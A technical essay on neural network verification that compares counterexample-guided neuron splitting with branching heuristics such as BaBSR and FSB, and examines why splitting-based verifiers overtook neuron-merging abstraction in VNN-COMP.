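*Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes a way to extract predicates from the proof that an error path is impossible. The new predicates exclude every abstract error path of that length, but paths of other lengths may survive and need further rounds of refinement, so the method does not guarantee that few false alarms remain.

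The running example has the same limitation. Only splitting the sum neuron first removes the counterexample at (1, −1), and so makes progress in the CEGAR sense. Yet splitting either neuron first leads to a tree with three leaves, because the sum neuron's split replaces that counterexample with an equally bad one at (1, 1).

The choice of neuron was also partly accidental because it depended on a tie-break between equally bad points. If the tie-break had picked (1, 1), the directional relaxation gap would have selected the difference neuron.

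A split chosen by the score can fail to remove the spurious counterexample when several neurons share the error. Suppose the property were y ≤ 2.4, which is still true, and a linear program returned (1, 0) as the worst point. The relaxed value there is 3, and each neuron contributes an error of 0.5. Splitting either neuron lowers the value only to 2.5 on its active side, so the point remains a counterexample. In a large network, hundreds of neurons may each contribute a small error, and removing a single point could take many splits.

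Even if every split removed a spurious counterexample, the method might not terminate, because a box contains infinitely many points and the verifier could remove them one at a time forever. Branch and bound on phases terminates because the network has finitely many neurons to split.

So it's not obvious that removing the latest counterexample makes a split better. CEGAR for programs leaves a similar choice open, because a counterexample narrows the possible refinements but doesn't rank them. Manevich, Field and colleagues (2007), in *Abstract Counterexample-based Refinement for Powerset Domains*, point out that there are often several ways to remove a spurious counterexample, which can differ in the program locations they refine. *Domain-Type-Guided Refinement Selection Based on Sliced Path Prefixes* (2015) derives several possible refinements from one infeasible path and uses a heuristic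 to select one, because the selection affects how well the analysis works.

### A motivating example that doesn't need the counterexample

Li and colleagues illustrate their case with two neurons that have equal output weights. Neuron A has the range [−2, 18] and neuron B has the range [−4, 4]. At the spurious counterexample, A's input is 8 and B's is 0.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
| --- | --- | --- |
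| Width of the range | 20 | 8 |
| Upper line | 0.9z + 1.8 | 0.5z + 2 |
| Input at the counterexample | 8 | 0 |
| Error at the counterexample | 1 | 2 |
| Error at the middle of the range | 1 | 2 |
| Height of the triangle | 1.8 | 2 |

A rule based on width picks A, although B causes twice as much error. This is a good argument against using width but a weak one for using counterexamples, because the heights of the two triangles (the constants in the upper lines) already rank B first. If both neurons have zero bias, BaBSR's scores are proportional to these heights, so BaBSR also picks B.

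The chosen inputs also happen to be the midpoints of the two ranges, so a verifier that measured the errors at the midpoints, without using a counterexample, would get the same numbers.

The second lopsided network above is a better example. The narrow neuron's weighted height is 2 and the wide neuron's is 0.75, and their weighted errors at the centre of the input box are 2 and 0.5. The narrow neuron scores higher on both measures, and only the error at the worst point identifies the wide one. Counterexamples can therefore provide information that simpler scores lack, but one hand-built network can't show how often they do.

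### Tests against BaBSR and FSB

Li and colleagues put all three heuristics into α,β-CROWN and ran them on three CIFAR-10 networks and one MNIST network. Each table cell gives the mean number of branches, with the median in brackets, and the share of queries that timed out.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1), 0% | 8 (0), 0% | 6 (0), 0% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5), 3% | 52,884 (4), 4% | 19,768 (3), 2% |
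| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52), 5% | 48,757 (50), 4% | 34,936 (32), 3% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0), 1% | 996 (0), 1% | 651 (0), 1% |

Most queries on Deep needed hardly any splitting. BaBSR's large mean branch count comes from a minority of harder queries, on which DRG-BaB did much better. Average time fell from 9.80 to 7.07 seconds, a much smaller reduction than in branches.

On Wide, DRG-BaB needed no more branches than BaBSR on 83% of queries, but its mean branch count was over 50% higher, mostly because of four queries that timed out. The paper's total and average times imply 100 queries per CIFAR-10 network, so DRG-BaB explored about 5.3 million branches on Wide in total. It averaged only 227 branches on the queries that both it and a variant described below solved, so nearly all the branches must come from a few queries, mainly the four timeouts, at over a million branches each.

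The same calculation holds for the other heuristics on Wide and Base, where each mean is about 10,000 to 13,000 times the number of timeouts. DRG-BaB's mean is therefore worse than BaBSR's on Wide because it had one more timeout, and better on Base because it had one fewer. I wouldn't conclude much from either difference.

FSB, which doesn't use a counterexample, had the lowest mean number of branches on all four networks. Its lead on Wide and Base again depends on one or two queries, but its medians there are also the lowest. These results count somewhat against the claim that the counterexample is the best guide to a split. They are consistent with the fact that measuring a bound after a trial split can indirectly reveal the cause of a failure.

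FSB spends time on its trials, so DRG-BaB had the lower median time on every network. FSB had the lower mean time on three of the four networks, but not on Deep, where its mean was 10.27 seconds. Li and colleagues treat FSB as a reference for the quality of splits rather than a direct competitor, which is reasonable because DRG-BaB's score needs no trials. But α,β-CROWN normally uses FSB, so a user would want to know which of the two solves more queries, and here FSB solved slightly more.

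### How much the counterexample contributes

DRG-BaB differs from BaBSR in several ways, so Li and colleagues also tested variants that change one part at a time. One variant measures the errors at the centre of the input region. Another uses the height of each triangle, which doesn't depend on any point. A third keeps the counterexample but replaces A with the gradient of the real network. The table gives the mean number of branches, with medians in brackets.

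| Where the error is measured | Source of the weight | Deep | Wide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| counterexample | linear bound | 8 (0) | 52,884 (4) |
| centre of the region | linear bound | 11 (0) | 79,847 (4) |
| nowhere, height only | linear bound | 11,385 (0) | 96,097 (3) |
| counterexample | real gradient | 310,939 (44) | 695,209 (984,787) |

On Deep, the centre did almost as well as the counterexample, and both did far better than the height. So it helps to measure the error at a typical point instead of at its peak, but that point didn't have to be a counterexample. For a neuron in the first layer, the error at the centre is half the smaller of −l and u, where l and u are the ends of the neuron's range. The centre variant is therefore close to a fixed score that any verifier could compute without a counterexample.

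On Wide, splitting at the counterexample instead of the centre reduced the mean number of branches by a third but left the median unchanged. The paper doesn't report timeouts for the variants, but at 1.3 million branches per timeout, about two fewer timeouts in 100 queries would account for the difference. This is weak evidence for the counterexample.

The worst variant in the table also used the counterexample. An inactive ReLU passes on no gradient, so this variant can assign zero weight to a neuron that causes a large error in the relaxation. In the running example, the sum neuron's input at (1, −1) is exactly 0. Most software sets the slope of a ReLU to 0 there, so the one neuron responsible for the error would get zero weight. The coefficient A avoids this because it comes from the relaxed network, where the error occurs.

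Another variant counts errors in the lower lines as well as the upper ones. Both variants use the same counterexample, and the table covers only queries that both solved.

| Network | Mean branches, both kinds of error | Mean branches, upper errors only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep | 976 | 9 |
| Wide | 1,334 | 227 |
| Base | 43,855 | 578 |

Across the three networks, leaving out the lower errors gave fewer branches on 124 queries, the same number on 167 and more on one. So the blind spot in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) rarely seems to matter. On Deep, leaving out the lower errors made a much larger difference than moving from the centre to the counterexample. Much of DRG-BaB's success thus comes from information about which errors the solver's optimiser can reduce by itself, rather than from the counterexample.

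### NeVer2's negative result

An earlier experiment found that counterexamples made the choice of neurons worse. *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks* (Demarchi and Guidotti, 2022) describes how they added a CEGAR step to their verifier, NeVer2. NeVer2 represents a set of possible values as a star set, a region described by linear constraints and a linear map, and passes it through the network layer by layer. At each unstable neuron, it either applies the triangle relaxation and keeps one set, or splits the set in two.

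NeVer2's existing method splits the neuron with the largest triangle in each layer. Each triangle's area is −ul/2, and the tool computes these areas after refining the earlier layers.

The CEGAR version first runs the whole analysis with triangles. If that fails, it samples an output from the part of the approximated output set that violates the property. It then searches for an input whose real output is as close as possible to that sample, by repeatedly sampling points around the best input so far. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's output, to estimate how much each neuron matters at that input. One variant multiplies relevance by triangle area and refines the six highest-scoring neurons in the network. The other uses relevance to weight the usual ranking and refines one neuron in each of six layers.

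The test covered nine ACAS Xu cases in which the property is true but triangle relaxations alone could not prove it. All methods refined six neurons, and the researchers ran each case ten times because the search for a counterexample is random. The existing method proved all nine cases. The two CEGAR variants succeeded in 58 and 55 of 90 runs, and each proved only four of the cases in all ten runs. Neither variant was consistently faster than the existing method.

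Demarchi and Guidotti attribute the difference mainly to when the measurements are made. Splitting a neuron changes the triangles in later layers. The existing method accounts for this when it picks the next neuron, whereas the CEGAR variants choose all six neurons from the original analysis.

The result is weaker evidence against counterexamples than it first appears, because the experiment changed both the information the tool used and when it used it. The relevance scores also describe the real network, and DRG-BaB did very badly when it took its weights from that network. NeVer2 also refined only once, while a full CEGAR loop would have looked for a new counterexample after each refinement. The experiment does show that a counterexample cannot replace up-to-date bounds.

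### Tracing a counterexample back to one neuron

Antal, Link and Ábrahám developed another CEGAR method for star sets in 2025, which Link (2025) describes in detail in *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR*. The method traces the counterexample backwards through the network instead of scoring every neuron. At each step, a solver looks for an earlier value that the real operation maps to the current one. If the trace reaches an allowed input, the violation is genuine. If no earlier value exists, the approximation at that neuron introduced the false behaviour, and the method replaces that approximation with an exact split.

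In the running example, the false output of 3 comes from outputs of 1 for the sum neuron and 2 for the difference neuron. The difference neuron outputs 2 when its input, x1 − x2, is 2. For the sum neuron to output 1, x1 + x2 must be 1. Both conditions hold only if x1 = 1.5, which is outside the allowed range. The trace therefore stops at the sum neuron, which DRG-BaB also selects.

Link proves a form of the progress property for this method. After the exact split, none of the resulting sets contains the value that had no valid predecessor. But the false output can still be reachable by another route. The thesis describes this as unlikely in practice, but it happens in the running example, where the refined network can still output 3 at (1, 1).

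Removed counterexamples can also return, since the tool may rebuild a later part of the tree with the same neuron approximated again. The fastest version avoided this by treating a neuron exactly everywhere once any trace had ended at it. This took 287 seconds on the largest drone network, compared with 534 when refining only where needed. Less lazy refinement was therefore better, at least when each trace takes a lot of computation.

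The main test used eight networks that control a drone's altitude. It compared the best version of the CEGAR method with exact analysis, which splits every unstable neuron. The time limit was one hour.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Exact analysis | CEGAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AC1 | 48 | 13.1 s | 12.0 s |
| AC2 | 96 | 3.6 s | 7.9 s |
| AC3 | 192 | 159.4 s | 87.4 s |
| AC4 | 384 | timeout | 1,555.6 s |
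| AC5 | 56 | 1.5 s | 3.6 s |
| AC6 | 112 | 5.3 s | 7.5 s |
| AC7 | 224 | 139.5 s | 314.3 s |
| AC8 | 448 | 94.2 s | 286.7 s |

CEGAR was faster than exact analysis on three networks and slower on five. On AC3, it needed one refinement and two output sets, where exact analysis produced 81 sets. On AC7, it also produced far fewer sets, 14 against 88, but took more than twice as long. Triangles add variables and constraints to every set, so each check is harder, and tracing requires extra checks. Exact analysis was faster on all three networks known to violate the property (AC5, AC6 and AC8), where it could stop at the first violation. With input ranges ten times as wide, CEGAR finished none of the eight networks and exact analysis finished one.

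These results show that a counterexample can identify a few important neurons, and that finding them this way can take longer than splitting everything. Link didn't test another selection rule, so we can't tell whether the chosen neurons were better than those a faster rule would have picked.

### A test that could decide the matter

The clearest experiment would keep the verifier, the bounds and the scoring formula fixed, and change only where the verifier measures the errors. It could compare the worst point, the centre of the region and a random corner. Li and colleagues have already compared the worst point with the centre on two networks, but most of their queries were too easy or too hard to show whether the choice mattered.

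A better set would contain true properties that need hundreds or thousands of splits and that every version can finish. Researchers could then compare tree sizes query by query, without timeouts dominating the average or a lucky order finding a violation early. If the worst point produced smaller trees than both the centre and random corners on a range of networks, the counterexample would be adding useful information. If all three did about equally well, the benefit would come from the formula.

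The comparison with FSB needs a different design, because FSB measures improvements directly but only for the neurons on its shortlist. One could add the neuron with the largest directional relaxation gap to that list and record how often FSB picks it. This would require computing two more bounds per decision. FSB would pick the added neuron in the second lopsided network, where its own shortlist leaves out the better split. If this happened often and the trees became smaller, counterexamples would be a way to find good splits that the existing scores miss.

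## Why splitting overtook neuron merging

Every leading verifier splits in some way, and none is known for merging neurons. The best record of this is the annual competition, VNN-COMP, for which Kaulen and colleagues rank seven tools in 2025 and Ladner and colleagues rank thirteen in 2026. No tool description in either report mentions neuron merging.

The table gives scores from the 2026 regular track, which had 24 benchmarks worth up to 100 points each. Zonotopes are symmetric convex shapes that some tools use to represent sets of possible values.

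| Place in 2026 (2025) | Tool | Score | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (1) | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | bound propagation and branch and bound on a GPU |
| 2 (new) | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | several bounding methods, branch and bound on a GPU |
| 3 (3) | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | zonotopes, input or phase splits |
| 4 (2) | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | phase decisions and learned conflicts |
| 5 (5) | NNV | 1,149.5 | star sets, from coarse to exact |
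| 6 (4) | CORA | 1,055.5 | zonotopes, input and phase splits together |
| 9 (new) | SuperSimple | 665.3 | attacks and bound propagation, no splits |

Comparing SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple found 1,007 violations, close to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Splitting explains only part of that gap, because SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and took part in 17 benchmarks instead of 24.

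CORA's developers have their own merging method, the one used for the two-part proofs described earlier. However, their descriptions of both competition entries list splitting but not merging.

The 2026 networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest network in the merging experiments described earlier was an MNIST classifier with 1,536 hidden neurons and about half a million parameters. The competition results therefore show that splitting dominates, but not how a merging tool would have done.

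### Smaller networks and larger trees

A verifier's running time is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the time each one takes. Merging neurons reduces the time per subproblem. In a fully connected network with w neurons per layer, passing one linear bound back through a layer takes about w² multiplications, so halving the width cuts that time to about a quarter.

But the merged network is coarser, so the verifier may have to split more often. Each extra level of splitting doubles the number of leaves, and two extra levels on every path cancel the fourfold saving. (If the verifier also recomputes the range of every hidden neuron in each subproblem, the work grows with w³, and it takes three levels.)

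If merging leaves a fraction r of the neurons in each layer, each subproblem takes r² times as much computation as before. The table applies this formula to network sizes that the merging papers report.

| Tool and queries | Neurons, original / abstract | Relative cost per subproblem | Extra levels that cancel the saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEGAR-NN, first robustness tests | 310 / 104 | 0.11 | 3.1 |
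| NARv, ACAS Xu, radius 0.02 | 300 / 210 | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| ARVerifier, deepest MNIST network, radius 0.02 | 1,536 / 1,484 | 0.93 | 0.1 |
| ARVerifier, smallest MNIST network, radius 0.02 | 512 / 560 | 1.20 | no saving |
| CEGAR-NN, ACAS Xu, radius 0.03 | 300 / 887 | 8.7 | no saving |

The first row, which looks best, covers only the 805 of 900 queries that CEGAR-NN solved. Zhao and colleagues found that almost all of the 900 properties are false, so few of them required a full proof. In the last two rows, merging made each subproblem require more computation because the tools merged too few of the copies they had added during preprocessing. Many weights in the copied network are zero, so software that skips zeros would do somewhat better than these figures.

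Merging could still save a lot of time by removing unstable neurons, since removing ten could shrink the tree a thousandfold. The merging papers report how many neurons remain but not how many of them are unstable, so the size of this effect is unknown.

There are reasons to expect less than the formula promises. Copying an unstable neuron produces at least two unstable neurons, and merging can even make an unstable neuron out of stable ones. Take

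ReLU(u1 − 2u2 − 1.5) and ReLU(u2 − 2u1 − 1.5),

with u1 and u2 between 0 and 1 and both neurons raising the output. Neither neuron's input ever exceeds −0.5, so both are always inactive. Merging takes the larger of each pair of weights and produces ReLU(u1 + u2 − 1.5), whose input ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. The verifier may now have to split a neuron where previously it had none to split. A tool that deletes inactive neurons first would avoid this particular case.

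Two of the 2026 benchmarks also suggest that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, which turns stable neurons into unstable ones to make a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. The other benchmark uses image classifiers trained for robustness, some of them in a standard and a wider version. With small perturbations of CIFAR-10 images, α,β-CROWN timed out on 658 of 10,000 queries for the standard network and 1,433 for the wide one. With larger perturbations, and networks trained for them, it timed out on 134 queries for the standard network and 132 for the wide one.

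### How merging loses precision

The rule that makes merging sound can also make it very imprecise. For example, a network with two non-negative inputs, a and b, might pass both values unchanged through its hidden layers and output a + b. Every neuron is active for all allowed inputs, so bound propagation is exact and the verifier needs no splits.

If the tool merges the two neurons in each layer, starting at the last hidden layer and working backwards, each merge doubles the output. After L layers the output is 2^L(a + b), which is 64 times the true value with six hidden layers, the depth of the ACAS Xu networks. If the tool starts at the first layer instead, the result is only 2(a + b). The first merged neuron computes a + b and passes the same value to both neurons in the next layer, so merging those two loses no precision.

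Liu and colleagues also show by example that applying the same merges in a different order can produce a different network. Errors can therefore compound quickly with depth.

The copying step can lose precision even before the first merge. Let h = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(h + 1) − ReLU(h).

Both outer ReLUs are always active, so h cancels and bound propagation gives exactly y = 1. But h raises the output through one path and lowers it through the other, so the tool gives each path its own copy of h. The separate triangle relaxations don't force the two copies to be equal, and the best upper bound they give is 1.5. Xu and colleagues' example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), has the same problem, but here the preprocessing creates it.

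The best evidence that precision matters in practice is how many merges the tools have to undo. In the ACAS Xu tests by Liu and colleagues, one version of CEGAR-NN started with at most 24 hidden neurons, four per layer. It undid hundreds of merges before solving a query, which brought the network back up to between 684 and 828 hidden neurons on average.

Cohen and colleagues, who develop merging tools, say that merging has an intrinsic conflict between keeping the abstraction small and keeping it accurate. They add that repeated refinement can make the process slower than verifying the original network directly.

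Better merging reduces the problem, since NARv's final networks in the same tests were smaller than the originals. Like merging, triangle relaxations lose precision as networks get deeper, but a verifier can remove a triangle's error in one subproblem at a time, which it can't do with the error from merging.

### One abstraction for all inputs

CEGAR-NN and NARv build an abstract network that must be sound for the whole input set. An abstraction that is too coarse for the whole set may be precise enough for part of it.

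The running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) with the property y ≤ 2.5, shows the difference. Freezing both neurons at their upper bounds over the whole square gives y ≤ 4, which is too loose to prove the property. If the verifier splits the square at x1 = 0, each neuron outputs at most 1 on the half where x1 ≤ 0. Freezing both there gives y ≤ 2, which proves the property on that half without any ReLUs. On the other half, freezing still gives y ≤ 4, so the verifier needs the original neurons. A tool that built a separate abstraction for each half could use a trivial network for the first and the full network for the second.

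The experimental evidence for this explanation is indirect. CEGAR-NN ignores the input set when it merges neurons, while NARv uses bounds computed over that set. As the radius of the input set grew from 0.01 to 0.04, CEGAR-NN solved far fewer queries, while NARv solved about as many as before. This suggests that fitting the abstraction to the inputs helps, and a subproblem would allow a closer fit. But NARv also makes fewer copies and can freeze neurons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fitting the abstraction to the inputs.

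In Link's drone experiments, by contrast, treating a neuron exactly was faster when done everywhere than when done only where a counterexample required it. None of the experiments described so far compares global merging with merging inside each subproblem.

### Thousands of subproblems at once

Splitting suits graphics processors because many subproblems use the same network. The verifier can load the weights once and bound thousands of subproblems in parallel, changing only the phases and ranges.

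On the CIFAR-10 Wide network, Li and colleagues' method needed a median of 4 branches and 3.04 seconds per query, but a mean of 52,884 branches and 30.9 seconds. If about 3 seconds of each query is fixed overhead, each additional branch took roughly half a millisecond. Two extra levels of splitting, from 1,000 branches to 4,000, would then add less than 2 seconds. When the tree is small, extra splitting therefore adds very little time on a GPU, and using a smaller network saves very little.

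Merging works with batching as long as all the subproblems use the same merged network. But every refinement changes the network and, in most merging tools, restarts the search. Elboher and colleagues left parallel exploration of different abstractions to future work.

Merging separately in each subproblem would make batching harder. A layer connecting 512 neurons to another 512 has about 262,000 weights, which take up 1 megabyte in single precision. If 4,000 subproblems each had their own version of that layer, the weights would need about 4 gigabytes. The competition's GPU has 24 gigabytes of memory for all the layers and all other data.

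As a compromise, the verifier could build one merged network at the top of each subtree and use it to process all the subproblems below as a batch. An abstract network that is sound for one subproblem is also sound for every subproblem below it, because their input sets are subsets of its own.

The competition results give some support to the hardware explanation. In 2026 the top eight tools all ran on machines with a GPU, and the three that ran without one finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth. But PyRAT finished third in 2025 on a machine without a GPU, and NNV uses its GPU only for a method with probabilistic guarantees. Fast hardware evidently helps, but these rankings can't show whether it is the reason merging fell behind.

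### An outer loop around a splitting verifier

A merging tool passes its abstract network to a complete verifier, which usually works by splitting. Merging therefore could not fully replace splitting, and could at most have become a standard addition to a splitting verifier.

This doesn't explain why the leading tools leave that step out, since they readily add other components. α,β-CROWN, for example, uses cutting planes and sends some smaller networks to an integer-programming solver. In 2025 its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a violation and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons. They report that it cut both problem size and running time by more than half on networks used to prove that a control system is stable. NNV even has an outer loop that starts with a coarse analysis and moves to more precise ones when the proof fails.

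Merging creates some practical problems for the verifier inside the loop. *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* leaves α,β-CROWN out of its comparison between merging tools because α,β-CROWN needs manual tuning for different network sizes and abstraction methods. A merging tool changes the network's size repeatedly, so one set of settings may not suit every round.

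The competition's heavy penalty for wrong answers also discourages adding code that might contain mistakes. ARVerifier, the tool from that paper, solved seven more queries with α,β-CROWN than α,β-CROWN alone, but the penalty for a single unsound merge would be more than twice the points gained from those seven queries.

### Convolutional and residual networks

The merging tools in these experiments handle fully connected networks. Many competition networks also have convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image, or residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Some are vision transformers.

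According to the organisers' overview, six of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track consist entirely of fully connected ReLU networks. These six contain almost half of the queries (1,658 of 3,373), but every benchmark counts equally toward the final score. A tool limited to them could earn at most 600 points, which would have put it in eleventh place.

Liu and colleagues point out that a convolutional network can be rewritten as a fully connected one, and they cite other work that merges neurons in convolutional networks. But the rewritten network loses the shared weights. A layer that applies 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels to a 32 × 32 colour image has 432 weights, while the equivalent fully connected layer has about 50 million, nearly all of them zero.

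This limitation could easily lower a merging tool's overall score, but it can't explain the results on ACAS Xu. Those networks are small and fully connected, and α,β-CROWN was still faster on them alone than with ARVerifier.

### Effort and weak baselines

More teams have worked on splitting, so its lead may partly reflect better engineering. Teams may also have chosen splitting because it already worked better. α,β-CROWN won the highest-score award at VNN-COMP 2021, before most of the merging tools discussed here appeared.

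Vibecheck makes it harder to attribute splitting's lead to years of programming. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and it finished second in 2026. But it drew on published splitting methods that took years to develop. AI coding tools could now make a well-engineered merging verifier much easier to build.

Most reported gains from merging were measured against slower verifiers. Liu and colleagues chose Marabou because they considered it the most efficient tool in the 2021 competition, although α,β-CROWN scored highest. Cohen and colleagues ran Marabou on a single processor core and allowed up to three days per MNIST query.

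The ARVerifier experiments are the main exception, since they used α,β-CROWN with a GPU as well as two other verifiers. For all 336 queries, the table separates timeouts from solved queries using the reported averages, assuming each timeout counts as the full 30 minutes.

| Back end | Timeouts, alone / with merging | Total time on solved queries, alone / with merging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 20 / 13 | 3,399 s / 11,426 s |
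| VeriNet | 34 / 21 | 2,079 s / 13,645 s |
| Marabou | 64 / 48 | 38,693 s / 48,725 s |

With every back end, the entire saving came from fewer timeouts. The total time on solved queries went up, partly because they now included hard queries that had timed out without merging.

Merging reduced the number of timeouts by 35% with α,β-CROWN, 38% with VeriNet and 25% with Marabou. So merging still helped the stronger verifiers, but they had fewer timeouts to eliminate.

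This is the best evidence that merging could still be useful, perhaps as a fallback when ordinary splitting is about to time out. But seven queries are a small sample, α,β-CROWN ran with default settings, and the results don't separate proofs from violations. Cohen and colleagues note that slight changes to a query can greatly change a solver's running time, so some of the newly solved queries may have benefited from a different search rather than a smaller network.

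### Which explanations hold up

Loss of precision is the best-supported explanation, because the tools had to undo so many merges. It also accounts for how little computation merging saved per subproblem, since a network that has grown back takes no less computation to bound. The argument about computation is therefore convincing for the abstract networks that existing tools produce, but it would not apply to a method that removed many unstable neurons without losing much precision.

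Merging is probably absent from the competition largely because it supports a limited range of networks, but that does not explain its slower results on small, fully connected networks. GPU batching is another plausible reason splitting overtook merging. It clearly makes splitting faster, but nobody has measured how much it changes the comparison with merging.

The evidence on effort and baselines is mixed. Weak baselines made merging look better in absolute terms, but merging also helped the strongest verifier solve some queries it otherwise could not. Merging certainly depends on a complete verifier, but this explains only why it could not replace splitting altogether. It remains a conjecture that merging fails because it is global.

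### An experiment to separate them

ARVerifier comes closest to a controlled experiment, because it runs each verifier with and without merging. But it changes several things at once, and it reports running times but not the number of subproblems. A clearer experiment would compare four versions using the same back end, bounding method and queries.

| Version | Network that the verifier bounds |
| --- | --- |
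| plain | the original |
| copied | the original with the copies that merging needs, but no merges |
| global | one merged network for all inputs, refined after spurious counterexamples |
| local | a separate merged network for each subtree, built from that subtree's bounds |

The difference between "plain" and "copied" would measure the harm done by preprocessing, and the difference between "copied" and "global" would measure the effect of merging itself. Comparing "global" with "local" would test whether merging works better on smaller regions. For a fair comparison, both would need the same merging rule and the same limit on lost precision.

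The verifier should record the number of subproblems, the time per subproblem and the number of unstable neurons. If merging reduces the time per subproblem but increases the number of subproblems by a larger factor, the precision explanation is right. If merging removes unstable neurons and the tree shrinks, it is worth reconsidering.

Researchers could run all four versions on one CPU core, bounding one subproblem at a time, and again on a GPU with large batches. If global merging performed best on the CPU but not on the GPU, hardware would be a major cause of the shift to splitting. If it performed best on neither, hardware could not be the main cause.

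The queries should include true properties that need thousands of splits, on fully connected networks of several widths. False properties need a separate analysis. Repeating each query with the neurons in a different order would show how much the running time varies by chance.

A further test would address the queries that ARVerifier solves but the plain verifier times out on. It would run the plain verifier for a fixed time and, if there was still no answer, compare switching to merging with restarting the plain verifier using a different splitting order. Both would get the same remaining time. If restarting solved as many queries as merging did, the smaller network would not be the reason for ARVerifier's gains.
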